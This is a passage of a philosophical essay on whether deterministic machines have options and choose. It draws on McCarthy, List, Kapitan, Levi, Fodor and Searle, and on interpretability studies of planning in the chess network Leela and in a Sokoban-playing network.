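McCarthy and List therefore disagree less about the machine than about what to call free will. List does not want to credit it with richer capacities than it has, but his argument is consistent with the machine scoring its moves against each other. If the question is only whether the computer compares options, McCarthy has the better answer. List's criterion is also too broad for that question, because he allows an agent to consider its options in any way from slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive. A system might then count as choosing without comparing any consequences.

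A further objection is that List's criterion depends on the explainer's knowledge and tools. He writes that if an AI system were so complex that explaining it without agency became "practically infeasible", one could attribute free will to it as one does to people. In 1971 Dennett thought the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. By 2025 chess computers had become far more powerful, yet List used one as an example of something that is easy to explain without agency.

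Robert Nozick raised a similar problem for Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. In Dennett's retelling, which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes, we are to them "as simple thermostats are to clever engineers". They don't need to treat us as agents, so if agency depends on that need, we are agents for each other but not for the Martians. Dennett replied in *True Believers* that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can place the same order with many different movements of her fingers or voice, all with the same effect on the market. Someone who tracked only the particles would not see what those movements have in common.

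This reply works only if the intentional explanation is more than a stopgap. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett distinguishes two reasons for explaining an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants. One is that we don't know the chemistry. The other is that the explanation brings out patterns that a chemical account would miss. Those patterns are in the animal's behaviour whoever is looking. List seems to rely on the first reason, our ignorance, when he speaks of what is practically infeasible.

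List could answer that explanations are only evidence, which can change while the facts stay the same. But then there must be some fact about the system for them to be evidence of, and his own account of control offers a good candidate. He says that a system's goals or representations control an action only if the action depends on them. This means that without them the system would not have acted as it did, and with them it would act the same way in similar circumstances.

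Someone who can change a system's internal state can test whether it compares options by altering what it has computed about an option it rejects. If she raises the score of a rejected square enough in the look-ahead program, the program will take that square instead. The table program has no such score. She could overwrite the move in its table, but that would change the answer itself rather than a prediction the answer depends on.

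### Look-ahead inside a chess network

McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess would have to consider alternatives, since the game is too large for a table listing a move for every position. Neural networks make it harder to tell whether a program does this. A network that takes in a position and puts out a move might have learned to look ahead, or it might rely on many rules of thumb about what good moves look like.

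Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, looks ahead, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines this network with a programmed search, but they studied the network without the search. In a single pass through 15 layers of processing, the network assigns a probability to every legal move. It had been trained to match the results of searches by an earlier version. Nobody had programmed the network to look ahead, yet it played at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

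The test used about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The h4 square is important only because of White's second move. If Leela chose the knight move without looking ahead, there would be no obvious reason for information stored for h4 to affect that choice much.

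Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers could test how much each square affected its choice of move. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered which move the network preferred. They then copied the numbers for one square from the network's run on the changed position into its run on the original, and recorded how much less likely the correct move became. In the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the square of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to the correct move's probability falling from 50% to 13%. The researchers also tested the other squares, leaving out the changed square and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of these in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

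The researchers also found a component that passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this link, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to identify the player's second move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random settings.

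The probe alone would not show that the network uses this information, but the interventions do. They are strong evidence that in difficult positions Leela computes a future move and that the result affects its current one. But a system can compute a future move without comparing it with anything. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and said they had not tested whether the network compares several lines.

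Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question with the same network. He first found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, which weakened with distance. He then selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the *follow-up* to one move often made the network more likely to play the other. In some of these positions, the component that carries information back from later moves did so separately for each line.

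Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities have to add up to one and anything that makes one move look worse increases the other's share. The result therefore does not show a separate step in which the network weighs one line against the other. But an ordinary chess program has no such step either, beyond scoring the moves and picking the highest. Cruz's results suggest that information about where one move leads affects whether the network plays the other, which is what matters here. He wrote that he could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

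The network can look ahead and still not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out which move Leela's network would choose if processing stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the correct move at an earlier layer but did not in its final output. The look-ahead in these "forgotten puzzles" seemed to work normally. Interventions on the squares of future moves had effects similar to those Jenner's team found, and a probe could still identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

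The last layers seem to have replaced the solution with safer play. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involved giving up material, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues used steering, adding a chosen direction to the network's internal activity. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also failed some puzzles it had solved before, but its success rate on a general set of puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

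Leela does not seem to abandon the correct move out of caution, as a person might reasonably decide against a brilliant sacrifice if she doubted her calculation. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, so in those the line that the network abandoned wins outright. The network also has a second output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that used these estimates to compare the two moves, as McCarthy's mechanism does, would nearly always have chosen the correct one. Leela's usual search does make such comparisons, and it solves the forgotten puzzles if it runs long enough.

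Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on Leela's move in a single pass. The network does part of what McCarthy described, since it works out some consequences of possible moves, but it does not reliably choose its move based on those consequences.

### Rival routes in Sokoban

The best evidence of a network comparing options comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid with walls until each box is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Several teams have studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019 and trained by trial and error. It repeats its processing three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. Nobody gave it an explicit model of what its actions would do.

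Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search produces several possible plans, predicts how each would turn out and selects the one with the highest value. Using probes that read the network's internal activity, they could predict how the boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing this activity often changed which way the network pushed a box, so the network was using this plan.

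The plan also improved with time. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. Even without the forced wait, it sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Although this behavior closely resembles stopping to think, the researchers found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

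Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) were more willing to credit the network with evaluation in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when acting. The network seemed to build its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one example, its internal plan began with an obvious route for a box, but that route was blocked and a longer one replaced it. Replacing a route that fails is a kind of evaluation, but it does not show that the network can choose between two routes that would both work.

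In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined this case and worked out much of the network's mechanism from its connections. Particular groups of numbers, which they call path channels, store the direction a box will move from each square. Erasing the contents of these channels reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along it and removes its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

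The researchers then built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first both routes were active inside the network, but the channels for different directions inhibit each other, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the weaker one. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this inhibition, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks that they had trained separately. This fills the gap the 2024 study left, because the network represents two workable options and has a mechanism that selects one.

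This network also shows what is wrong with making choice depend on how hard a system is to explain. In explaining it, researchers discovered how it chooses between routes. Yet the better they understand it, the more feasible it becomes to explain its behaviour without beliefs and desires, which would weaken the case for calling it a chooser under List's wording about infeasibility.

The comparison is still crude. Taufeeque and colleagues think the strength of a route's activity works somewhat like a score, but this score does not reflect the route's length, even though the network lost points for every step in training. The network usually takes the shorter route because it extends each route by only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect a box to its target first and then suppress the other. This means the network does not have to represent that a route is shorter in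 order to favor it. The researchers were able to exploit this process to make the network take the longer of two routes.

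## Can a system whose next step is fixed have options?

A navigation program compares route A with route B and chooses A. Given its code, map and traffic data, it could not have chosen B. Some people conclude that B was never an option, only an item on a list that the program was bound to reject.

This argument works only if an option has to be something the agent could take with everything else in the world exactly as it is. If determinism is true of people too, then nobody has options in that sense. Many philosophers do not find this troubling. In a survey List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Someone who uses the argument against machines but not people therefore needs either evidence that human choices are undetermined or a reason why deliberation in particular requires open alternatives.

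### Deliberating about a choice one believes to be fixed

The philosopher Richard Taylor argued that someone who deliberates must assume that what she does will be up to her, and that she cannot assume this if she thinks conditions outside her control have already settled her choice. Peter van Inwagen concluded that people who reject free will lead "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency", because they contradict their theory every time they act deliberately.

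On Taylor's view, a program with accurate information about its own workings could not deliberate, because it would have to represent its next choice as fixed. Without that information, it could deliberate, but only by wrongly representing its next choice as open.

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, agrees that a deliberator must take her alternatives to be open, but denies that she must take them to be undetermined. He imagines a hiker who stops at a fork and considers both paths. A companion asks whether anything will cause him to choose one of them. The hiker says he is unaware of any such thing and that, "as far as I can tell", the choice is entirely up to him. Kapitan takes that qualification seriously. On his analysis, a person presumes that an act is open to her if she presumes two things:

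1. She would do it if and only if she chose to.
2. Nothing that she believes settles whether she will do it.

Neither condition is enough alone. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, knows she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she does not deliberate about it, because she dislikes the taste, it gives her a rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. A man in a room knows that at 11 o'clock the only door will either fly open or stay locked. His beliefs do not settle which will happen, but he cannot deliberate about opening the door, because his choice would make no difference.

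Nadia still has 32 flavours to choose from. Suppose an astrologer tells her it is already determined that she won't choose a particular one, without saying which, and she believes it. On Taylor's view, she can no longer deliberate about what to order. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia knows that she will get a flavour only if she chooses it, and thinking about the flavours is how she will find one she likes. The same is true if she believes that her whole choice is determined. She then believes that something has already fixed what she will order, but she doesn't believe of any particular flavour, such as pistachio, that she is bound to order it or bound not to.

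The reply defeats the charge of inconsistency. Taylor's argument requires deliberators to believe that their act is not fixed, but ordinary deliberation seems to involve only *not believing* that it is fixed. Kapitan concedes that some of the remaining disagreement may be a conflict of intuitions for experimental psychology to settle. His analysis also covers only what deliberators presume, which can be false.

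A deterministic program can meet something like Kapitan's second condition. Until a chess program has finished its search, nothing in its memory settles which move it will make. McCarthy made a similar point about programs that decide by reasoning. Such a program has not computed in advance what it will do, so it is appropriate for it to treat itself as able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

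But Kapitan's deliberator also believes that her own beliefs leave the matter open. He allows that this belief may be only a disposition, one she could not put into words. An ordinary chess program lacks even that disposition. It scores each legal move without representing that it has not yet decided. It treats the moves as open, which is weaker than presuming that they are.

### Things a machine can do but won't

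McCarthy thought that even simple computer systems could represent "I can, but I won't". He explained what this means for a deterministic machine using finite automata, whose present state and incoming signals determine their next state. He imagined cutting one component's output wires and feeding signals into them from outside. The component *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it, whatever signals the component itself would send.

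Even in a completely deterministic system, there can be a difference between what a component won't do and what it can't do. In one example, three components interact, and the second works like a counter that starts at 0 and never goes down. At the first step, the first component sends a 2, so the counter jumps to 2 and will never show 1. If the first component had sent a 1, the counter would have shown 1, so the first component can make the counter show 1 but won't. The third component also sends signals to the counter, but they can only add to the 2 that is already coming, so it can't make the counter show 1.

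A system's options depend on where one draws the boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is at a person's joints, she can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take her over it. If it is where the nerves reach the muscles, she can't, because her muscles aren't strong enough. She can still ride a unicycle, even if she has never learned, because the right nerve signals would do it. McCarthy also imagined a boundary further in, between an "organ of will" and the part of the brain that holds her knowledge. With that boundary, she can't dial the president's secret telephone number, because she doesn't know it. One could keep narrowing the sense of "can" until a person can do only what she actually does. McCarthy thought this last sense would be superfluous, but the argument about route B relies on it.

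The linguist Angelika Kratzer argues that ordinary speech works in much the same way, and *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2012) adopts her account. On this account, "can" always means "can in view of something", which speakers usually leave unsaid. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. In Kratzer's example, a judge wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher replies that the murderer could not have, given the whole situation, including all of his dispositions, but this answers a different question from the judge's.

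The navigation program can display route B, given its map and its connection to the screen. It cannot display a route along a road that is missing from its map. This difference is real, and someone trying to improve the program would need to know about it. McCarthy noted a similar difference in politics. East Germany denied its citizens choices, but it did not deny them the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

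McCarthy's "can" is very broad, since it applies even to a car, which can do things that it won't do. He held that cars have no free will because they do not consider alternatives. His definition explains what a comparison of options is about, but it does not settle whether a given system makes one.

### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List sets a stricter condition for having options than McCarthy does. Suppose an obsession prevents someone from even trying to leave her house. The right signals to her muscles would take her through the door, and if she tried to leave, she would succeed. Yet most people would say that she can't leave. List concludes that doing otherwise must be a real possibility for the agent, not just something that would happen if she tried.

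This requirement of alternative possibilities is the second of his three conditions for free will, along with intentional agency and control over one's actions.

Dennett sometimes dropped the second condition. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly told his accusers "Here I stand; I can do no other" and yet took full responsibility for his stand. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his values.

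To reconcile the second condition with determinism, List distinguishes two levels of description. Suppose a system can be in either of two physical states, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each has exactly one successor.

| Physical state now | Physical state next | Agent's state now | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | *b* | *A* | *B* |
| *a*₂ | *c* | *A* | *C* |

Physically, everything is determined, since *b* always follows *a*₁ and *c* always follows *a*₂. But a description of the agent in terms of its beliefs and desires leaves out most of the physical detail. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ differ only in that detail, they are the same state of the agent, *A* = {*a*₁, *a*₂}. At this level two histories are possible, *A* then *B* and *A* then *C*, which are identical up to now and then diverge. In List's terms, both *B* and *C* are therefore possible for the agent.

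List gives the coarser level this authority because explanations of human behaviour depend on it. Removing an option can change what economists and psychologists predict people will do, even if nobody was going to choose that option. He holds that we should believe in whatever our best science of a subject needs, including magnetic fields in physics and options in the study of human behaviour.

One objection is that, on this model, a coin has alternatives too. "The coin is spinning" covers many physical states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails, so at that level the coin can land either way. List can answer that a coin has no goals and controls nothing, so it fails his other two conditions. This is a fair answer, but it means the two-level model doesn't distinguish choosing from being unpredictable at a coarse level of description.

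The model also has trouble with simple machines that do have goals. One example is a delivery robot that can take the lift or the stairs and always picks whichever it calculates to be faster. If the two are equally fast, it picks according to whether its clock shows an odd or an even millisecond. The robot's goals and information then leave both routes possible, as in the table, but the clock determines which one it takes, and its goals make no difference. If the lift is faster, the robot's goals and information do control its choice, but they allow only one outcome. The robot therefore never seems to have both alternatives and control over which one it takes.

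List considers a version of this worry about people: if Luther's state of mind was consistent with recanting, his refusal looks like a fluke. He replies that what is possible for an agent differs from what is rational for it or what it endorses. Both courses were possible for Luther, but he endorsed only one. This is plausible for people because they sometimes act against their own preferences, and the theories of behaviour that List relies on allow for this. The robot never acts against its preferences, so once a description includes its goal, its estimates and its rule, it has more than one possible action only when there is a tie.

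List accepts that his account would fail for people if psychology were deterministic. The equivalent of psychology is deterministic in many programs, including those that most clearly compare their options. The robot would still have alternatives if we described its general capacities but not its current estimates, but these would be much the same as the options McCarthy's definition gives it. Language models fit List's account better because nobody can yet derive what they will write from a description of their goals and beliefs, though that may only reflect how little anyone knows about them.

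Other philosophers object to List's argument even when it is applied to people. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agent level, given assumptions List needs. *No Easy Compatibilism* also criticizes List's argument.

List makes two other claims that do not depend on the two-level model. First, he argues that free will does not require unpredictability. His friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he will order something else, but he still chooses his drink, and his reasons make him predictable. Second, he argues that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought, which great apes largely lack even if they choose freely. A machine could therefore have options without deserving blame for the one it takes.

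### Predicting one's own choice

List's friends can safely predict what he will order, but it is less clear how List could use the same prediction while reading the menu. If he treats it as settled that he will order juice, he has nothing left to decide. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while also predicting what she will do. His paper *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends this thesis against Wlodek Rabinowicz.

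The thesis rules out partial belief about what one will choose, as well as certainty. In an example from Liu and Price, someone believes while choosing that she is 70% likely to do a certain thing. On Levi's view, even that makes no sense. One argument for this starts from the idea, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, that a person's degree of belief is the odds at which she would bet. Someone offered good odds on her own ordering juice can take the bet and then order juice, so her willingness to bet shows what the bet is worth to her, not how likely she thought she was to order juice.

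In his talk *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2015), which he later developed into an article, Hájek maintains that it is rational to assign probabilities to one's options while deliberating. James Joyce, another critic of Levi's thesis, also thinks that a deliberator can have beliefs about what she will do. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) traces much of the dispute to different uses of words such as "belief", "prediction" and "intention". Levi's thesis holds if degrees of belief are defined as betting odds, but a small extension of that definition makes it false.

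For a program, the 70% case looks harmless. A navigation program could keep a log showing that it has chosen route A on 70% of similar trips. That figure would not stop it from comparing the routes, because the expected-utility formula uses *P*(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome *given* an action, and does not use the probability of the action itself. The trouble starts when the program is certain. By the usual definition,

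*P*(*o* | *a*) = *P*(*o* and *a*) / *P*(*a*).

If the program predicts with certainty that it will not take route B, then *P*(*B*) is 0 and the expected journey time for B becomes 0/0, which is undefined, so the program can no longer compare B with the other routes. Hájek may therefore be right about probabilities in general, while Levi is right that a deliberator cannot use a *settled* prediction of its own choice as a premise.

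Announcing a prediction can also change the choice. Suppose a program reads a prediction of its next move and always does the opposite. An observer who keeps quiet can predict it perfectly, but no prediction shown to it will be correct. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that if an agent is free to choose, one cannot always predict what it will do, even with full information and no randomness in its decisions. The contrary program shows that such unpredictability can come from one line of deterministic code, so it is poor evidence of freedom. The opposite policy has a danger too, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. If an agent tends to do what a predictor says it will do, the predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to reveal.

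### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a case in which a program chooses badly because of how it reasons about its own output. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it is designed only to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own source code and to the source code of its simple world, which pays out whatever the program takes.

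Before acting, the program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

"if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*",

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since the $10 is obviously better. But if the search is long enough, the program will always take the $5.

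In standard logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false. So if the program does not take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get $1 million" are both true.

It also depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. With □*P* for "*P* is provable", the theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

If one can prove that a proof of *P* would guarantee that *P* is true, then one can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

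1. Suppose that there is a proof of *P*. The program will eventually find it and, because 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of *P* true. It does not take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
3. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The program can work this out for itself, because it knows the source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
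5. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

The program has made no logical mistake, since *P* is true given what the program does. But the second half of *P* is true only because the program does not take the $10, so it is a mistake to treat it as information about what taking the $10 would bring. More thinking will not correct this, and the program never observes what the $10 would have paid.

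Making the program slightly unsure of what it will do does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore expects the right-hand path to turn out badly, and if that is why it goes left, its reasoning is no better than before.

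A more promising remedy is to make the agent occasionally take a random action that it cannot predict, so that it learns what each action leads to. Even this can mislead it. Suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An unpredictable one-off theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an agent with a settled policy of stealing. The agent would therefore learn something false about that policy from the random theft.

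Another solution is for the agent to defy proofs about itself. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reports that an agent can avoid these spurious proofs only if it is willing to act against a proof that it will take a given action. Suppose the program takes the $10 whenever it proves that it won't. If its logic is consistent, it will never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. This resembles Levi's thesis in a formal setting, since the program protects its deliberation by acting against any prediction of its choice. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not.

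People take the $10 without difficulty. Someone who is sure she will take it may imagine an absurd explanation for taking the $5, such as having gone blind, but she still sees that she would end up with less money. Demski and Garrabrant think that human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands. They use the case to show how unclear the idea of "what would happen if I did this" is, even when everything about the situation is known. They do not expect future machines to get stuck on this particular choice.

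Chess programs avoid the problem by putting each legal move into a model of the game and calculating what follows, without trying to prove what they will do. McCarthy used a similar method when he cut a component's wires and fed in signals from outside. Demski and Garrabrant describe the designer as dividing the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and they say this division is most of the designer's work. For a deterministic system, having options seems to consist largely in having a model with such a hole. The system can then try out actions in the model that it will not take, without first working out whether it will take them.

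It is not always clear what a system should vary when it compares its options. Suppose two identical programs in identical situations must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. If one program varies its own action while holding the other's fixed, it will consider outcomes in which only one of them cooperates, although these can never happen. If it varies both actions together, it treats its choice as controlling a machine it has no contact with. Decision theorists disagree about which approach is right.

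### Whether randomness helps

If fixed outputs were all that kept machines from having options, a random number generator would solve the problem. Language models are usually run with one. The software around the model uses it to draw each next piece of text according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. In most systems the "random" numbers come from a deterministic formula, so restoring the starting number and repeating exactly the same computation will produce the same text. A developer could make the output truly undetermined by replacing the formula with a device that measures quantum events.

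It is hard to see how a random draw would give the model options it lacked before. Suppose a chess model gives castling a probability of 0.6 and taking the pawn 0.4, and the draw selects taking the pawn. The probabilities may reflect something about the two moves, but nothing about the moves explains why the less likely one came up this time. The delivery robot's clock broke ties in the same way. Philosophers who think human freedom requires undetermined choices face the same objection, that indeterminism would add only luck.

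Randomness can still be useful earlier in the process, when a system needs options to compare. Suppose that each attempt by a language model to repair a program has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others. If the software running the model generates five attempts and tests them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Without random numbers, it would get the same attempt five times. Randomness is used here to produce the options, not to choose among them, which is done by testing. A formula that produces varied numbers works as well for this as a quantum device would.

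Some people also look to quantum physics because they suspect that human minds depend on quantum processes that ordinary computers lack. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that such processes could not deliberate on their own. On their account, an agent must build a model of its surroundings, use the model to evaluate different actions, and reliably perform the best one. For example, a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus models each trip in turn, starting from the same information about the weather and the timetable. She has to use that information at least twice, so in effect she copies it.

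An ordinary computer copies information all the time, but quantum physics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose that a machine copies the two basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine must turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

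α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two real copies of the combination would instead be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero, in which case the original was not a combination at all.

Imperfect copies are possible, but they get worse as their number grows. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method for making *M* equally good copies of any unknown state scores (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*). The score is 5/6 for two copies and falls towards 2/3 as the agent considers more actions. Adlam and colleagues also show that even unlimited perfect copies would not be enough, because linearity prevents any purely quantum process from reliably picking the better of two results and acting on it. When the results are combinations, the process generally performs a mixture of the two actions.

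The argument covers only systems that are quantum throughout, with no measurement and no interaction with their surroundings that would make them behave classically. An agent that knows in advance it will meet only basic states like |0⟩ and |1⟩ can copy them perfectly, but it is then working as an ordinary computer does. The argument therefore does not rule out theories that combine quantum events with classical processing. Robert Kane, for instance, holds that undetermined events in the brain help to resolve conflicts between a person's motives. Adlam and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this would work physically. A person torn between two actions may think of a third and then need a new model of her situation, which again involves copying.

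One account of agency is neutral about determinism. It allows an agent's selection of an action to be partly, but not entirely, random. If this account is right, comparing options in deliberation requires information that the agent can store and reuse, which computers have. A quantum event in the brain might still make a human choice undetermined, but it could not compare the options.

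## Must the options mean anything to the machine?

When the navigation program compares routes A and B and the driver takes A, the drive along B never happens, so it cannot have affected the program. Something inside the program that stood for that drive did. An automatic door needs nothing like this, because the people who set off its sensor really are in front of it. A deliberator has to consider things that don't exist, and it can do that only if some of its internal states are about them. It therefore needs intentionality, which computers lack according to the third of the five denials. On that view, the numbers in the program stand for a road only because people read them that way.

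### Fodor's model of a considered choice

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1975), in *The Language of Thought*, built a theory of the mind on the need to represent what one might do. His first chapter gives a model of how people act after consideration. A woman selling her house could go through its five steps like this:

1. She finds herself in a certain situation. Two people have made offers for her house.
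2. She believes that certain options are open to her. She can take the first offer or the second.
3. She predicts the probable consequences of each. If she takes the first offer, there is a probability of 0.8 that the buyer will get a loan and pay $520,000. Otherwise she will have to sell later for $450,000. If she takes the second, she will get $510,000 in cash.
4. She ranks the consequences, in this case by how much money she ends up with.
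5. Her choice depends on the ranking and the probabilities. The first offer is worth 0.8 × 520,000 + 0.2 × 450,000 = $506,000 on average, so she takes the second.

Fodor called this a schema because it predicts nothing until someone fills in what the agent believes and prefers. He knew that people often act without going through the steps, but his argument requires only that some agents sometimes go through them.

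Such an agent must represent her situation, her possible acts, their consequences and an order of preference. She must also represent what she is doing as an act of a certain kind. Fodor's example is the Reverend Spooner, a clergyman famous for swapping sounds, who supposedly cried "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" To explain this, we have to mention the sentence he meant to say but didn't, "Will nobody pick my hat up?"

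Behaviourists, who explained what people do as trained responses to their surroundings, could not account for this. The possibility that a buyer's loan will fall through is not an event, so it cannot cause the seller to do anything, and although her thought of it is an event, behaviourists refused to appeal to events inside a person. Fodor concluded that deciding is a computation over representations of possible acts. "No representations, no computations. No computations, no model", he wrote.

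He also thought that these representations must form something like a language. There is no limit to how complicated an offer can be. A buyer might make hers conditional on selling her own flat to someone who is waiting for an inheritance. To consider a kind of offer she hasn't seen before, the seller needs to build new representations out of old parts, as people build new sentences out of familiar words. The representations must also be able to be true or false.

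Fodor makes a strong case that deliberators need representations, but a weaker one that they need an inner language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes his argument as an inference from the best psychological theories of the time, and philosophers still dispute it. The Sokoban network uses groups of numbers that look nothing like sentences to represent two rival routes for a box. Fodor could reply that this network can represent only pushes on a small grid, while the seller can consider almost anything.

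Even if deciding is computation, computers may not be able to decide, because a computation works on the form of symbols, such as their shapes or voltages, regardless of what they mean. Fodor's model explains how meaningful symbols could guide a choice, but not what makes them meaningful.

### The clerk who weighs no offers

John Searle argued that computation could never make the options meaningful to a machine. In his Chinese room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identified characters only by their shape and told him which ones to pass out in response to others. Without his knowing it, the people outside were sending in stories and questions, and his replies were as good as a native speaker's. He still would not understand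 a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacked, so Searle concluded that it would not understand the stories either.

A forerunner of the argument concerns choice. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote about a chess program that a person could carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person would not need to know how to play chess, or even that strings such as "N–QB7" were moves.

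Suppose that a clerk in such a room receives the two offers for the house in Chinese, with even the amounts written in characters she cannot read. Following her rules, she looks up some characters in tables and copies others out. These steps carry out the seller's calculation, and she passes out a slip that reads, in Chinese, "take the second offer". Something corresponding to each of Fodor's steps has happened, but the clerk has not weighed the offers. She does not know that anyone is selling a house, or what she has recommended against.

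Searle would say the same of a computer. He wrote that its symbols "have only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning they appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. The seller deliberates with the help of a tool if she reads the slip and thinks it over, but if she simply obeys it, then on Searle's view nobody has weighed the two offers.

Searle believed that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as one, and he accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. He denied only that running a program could be enough by itself. His argument also allows that the room compares two things. If someone changes the probability of the loan from 0.8 to 0.9, the first offer becomes worth $513,000 and the slip will read "take the first offer". The room therefore passes the test of whether altering what a system has computed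 about a rejected option can change its choice. The dispute is over whether the two things are offers for a house to anyone but the people outside.

The most common answer to Searle is the systems reply. It holds that the clerk is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the tables and her scrap paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese and weighs the offers. Searle answered that the clerk could memorise the rules and do everything in her head. She would then contain the whole system and still know nothing about any offers. If someone insisted that a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem inside her had weighed them, Searle would say that this subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which.

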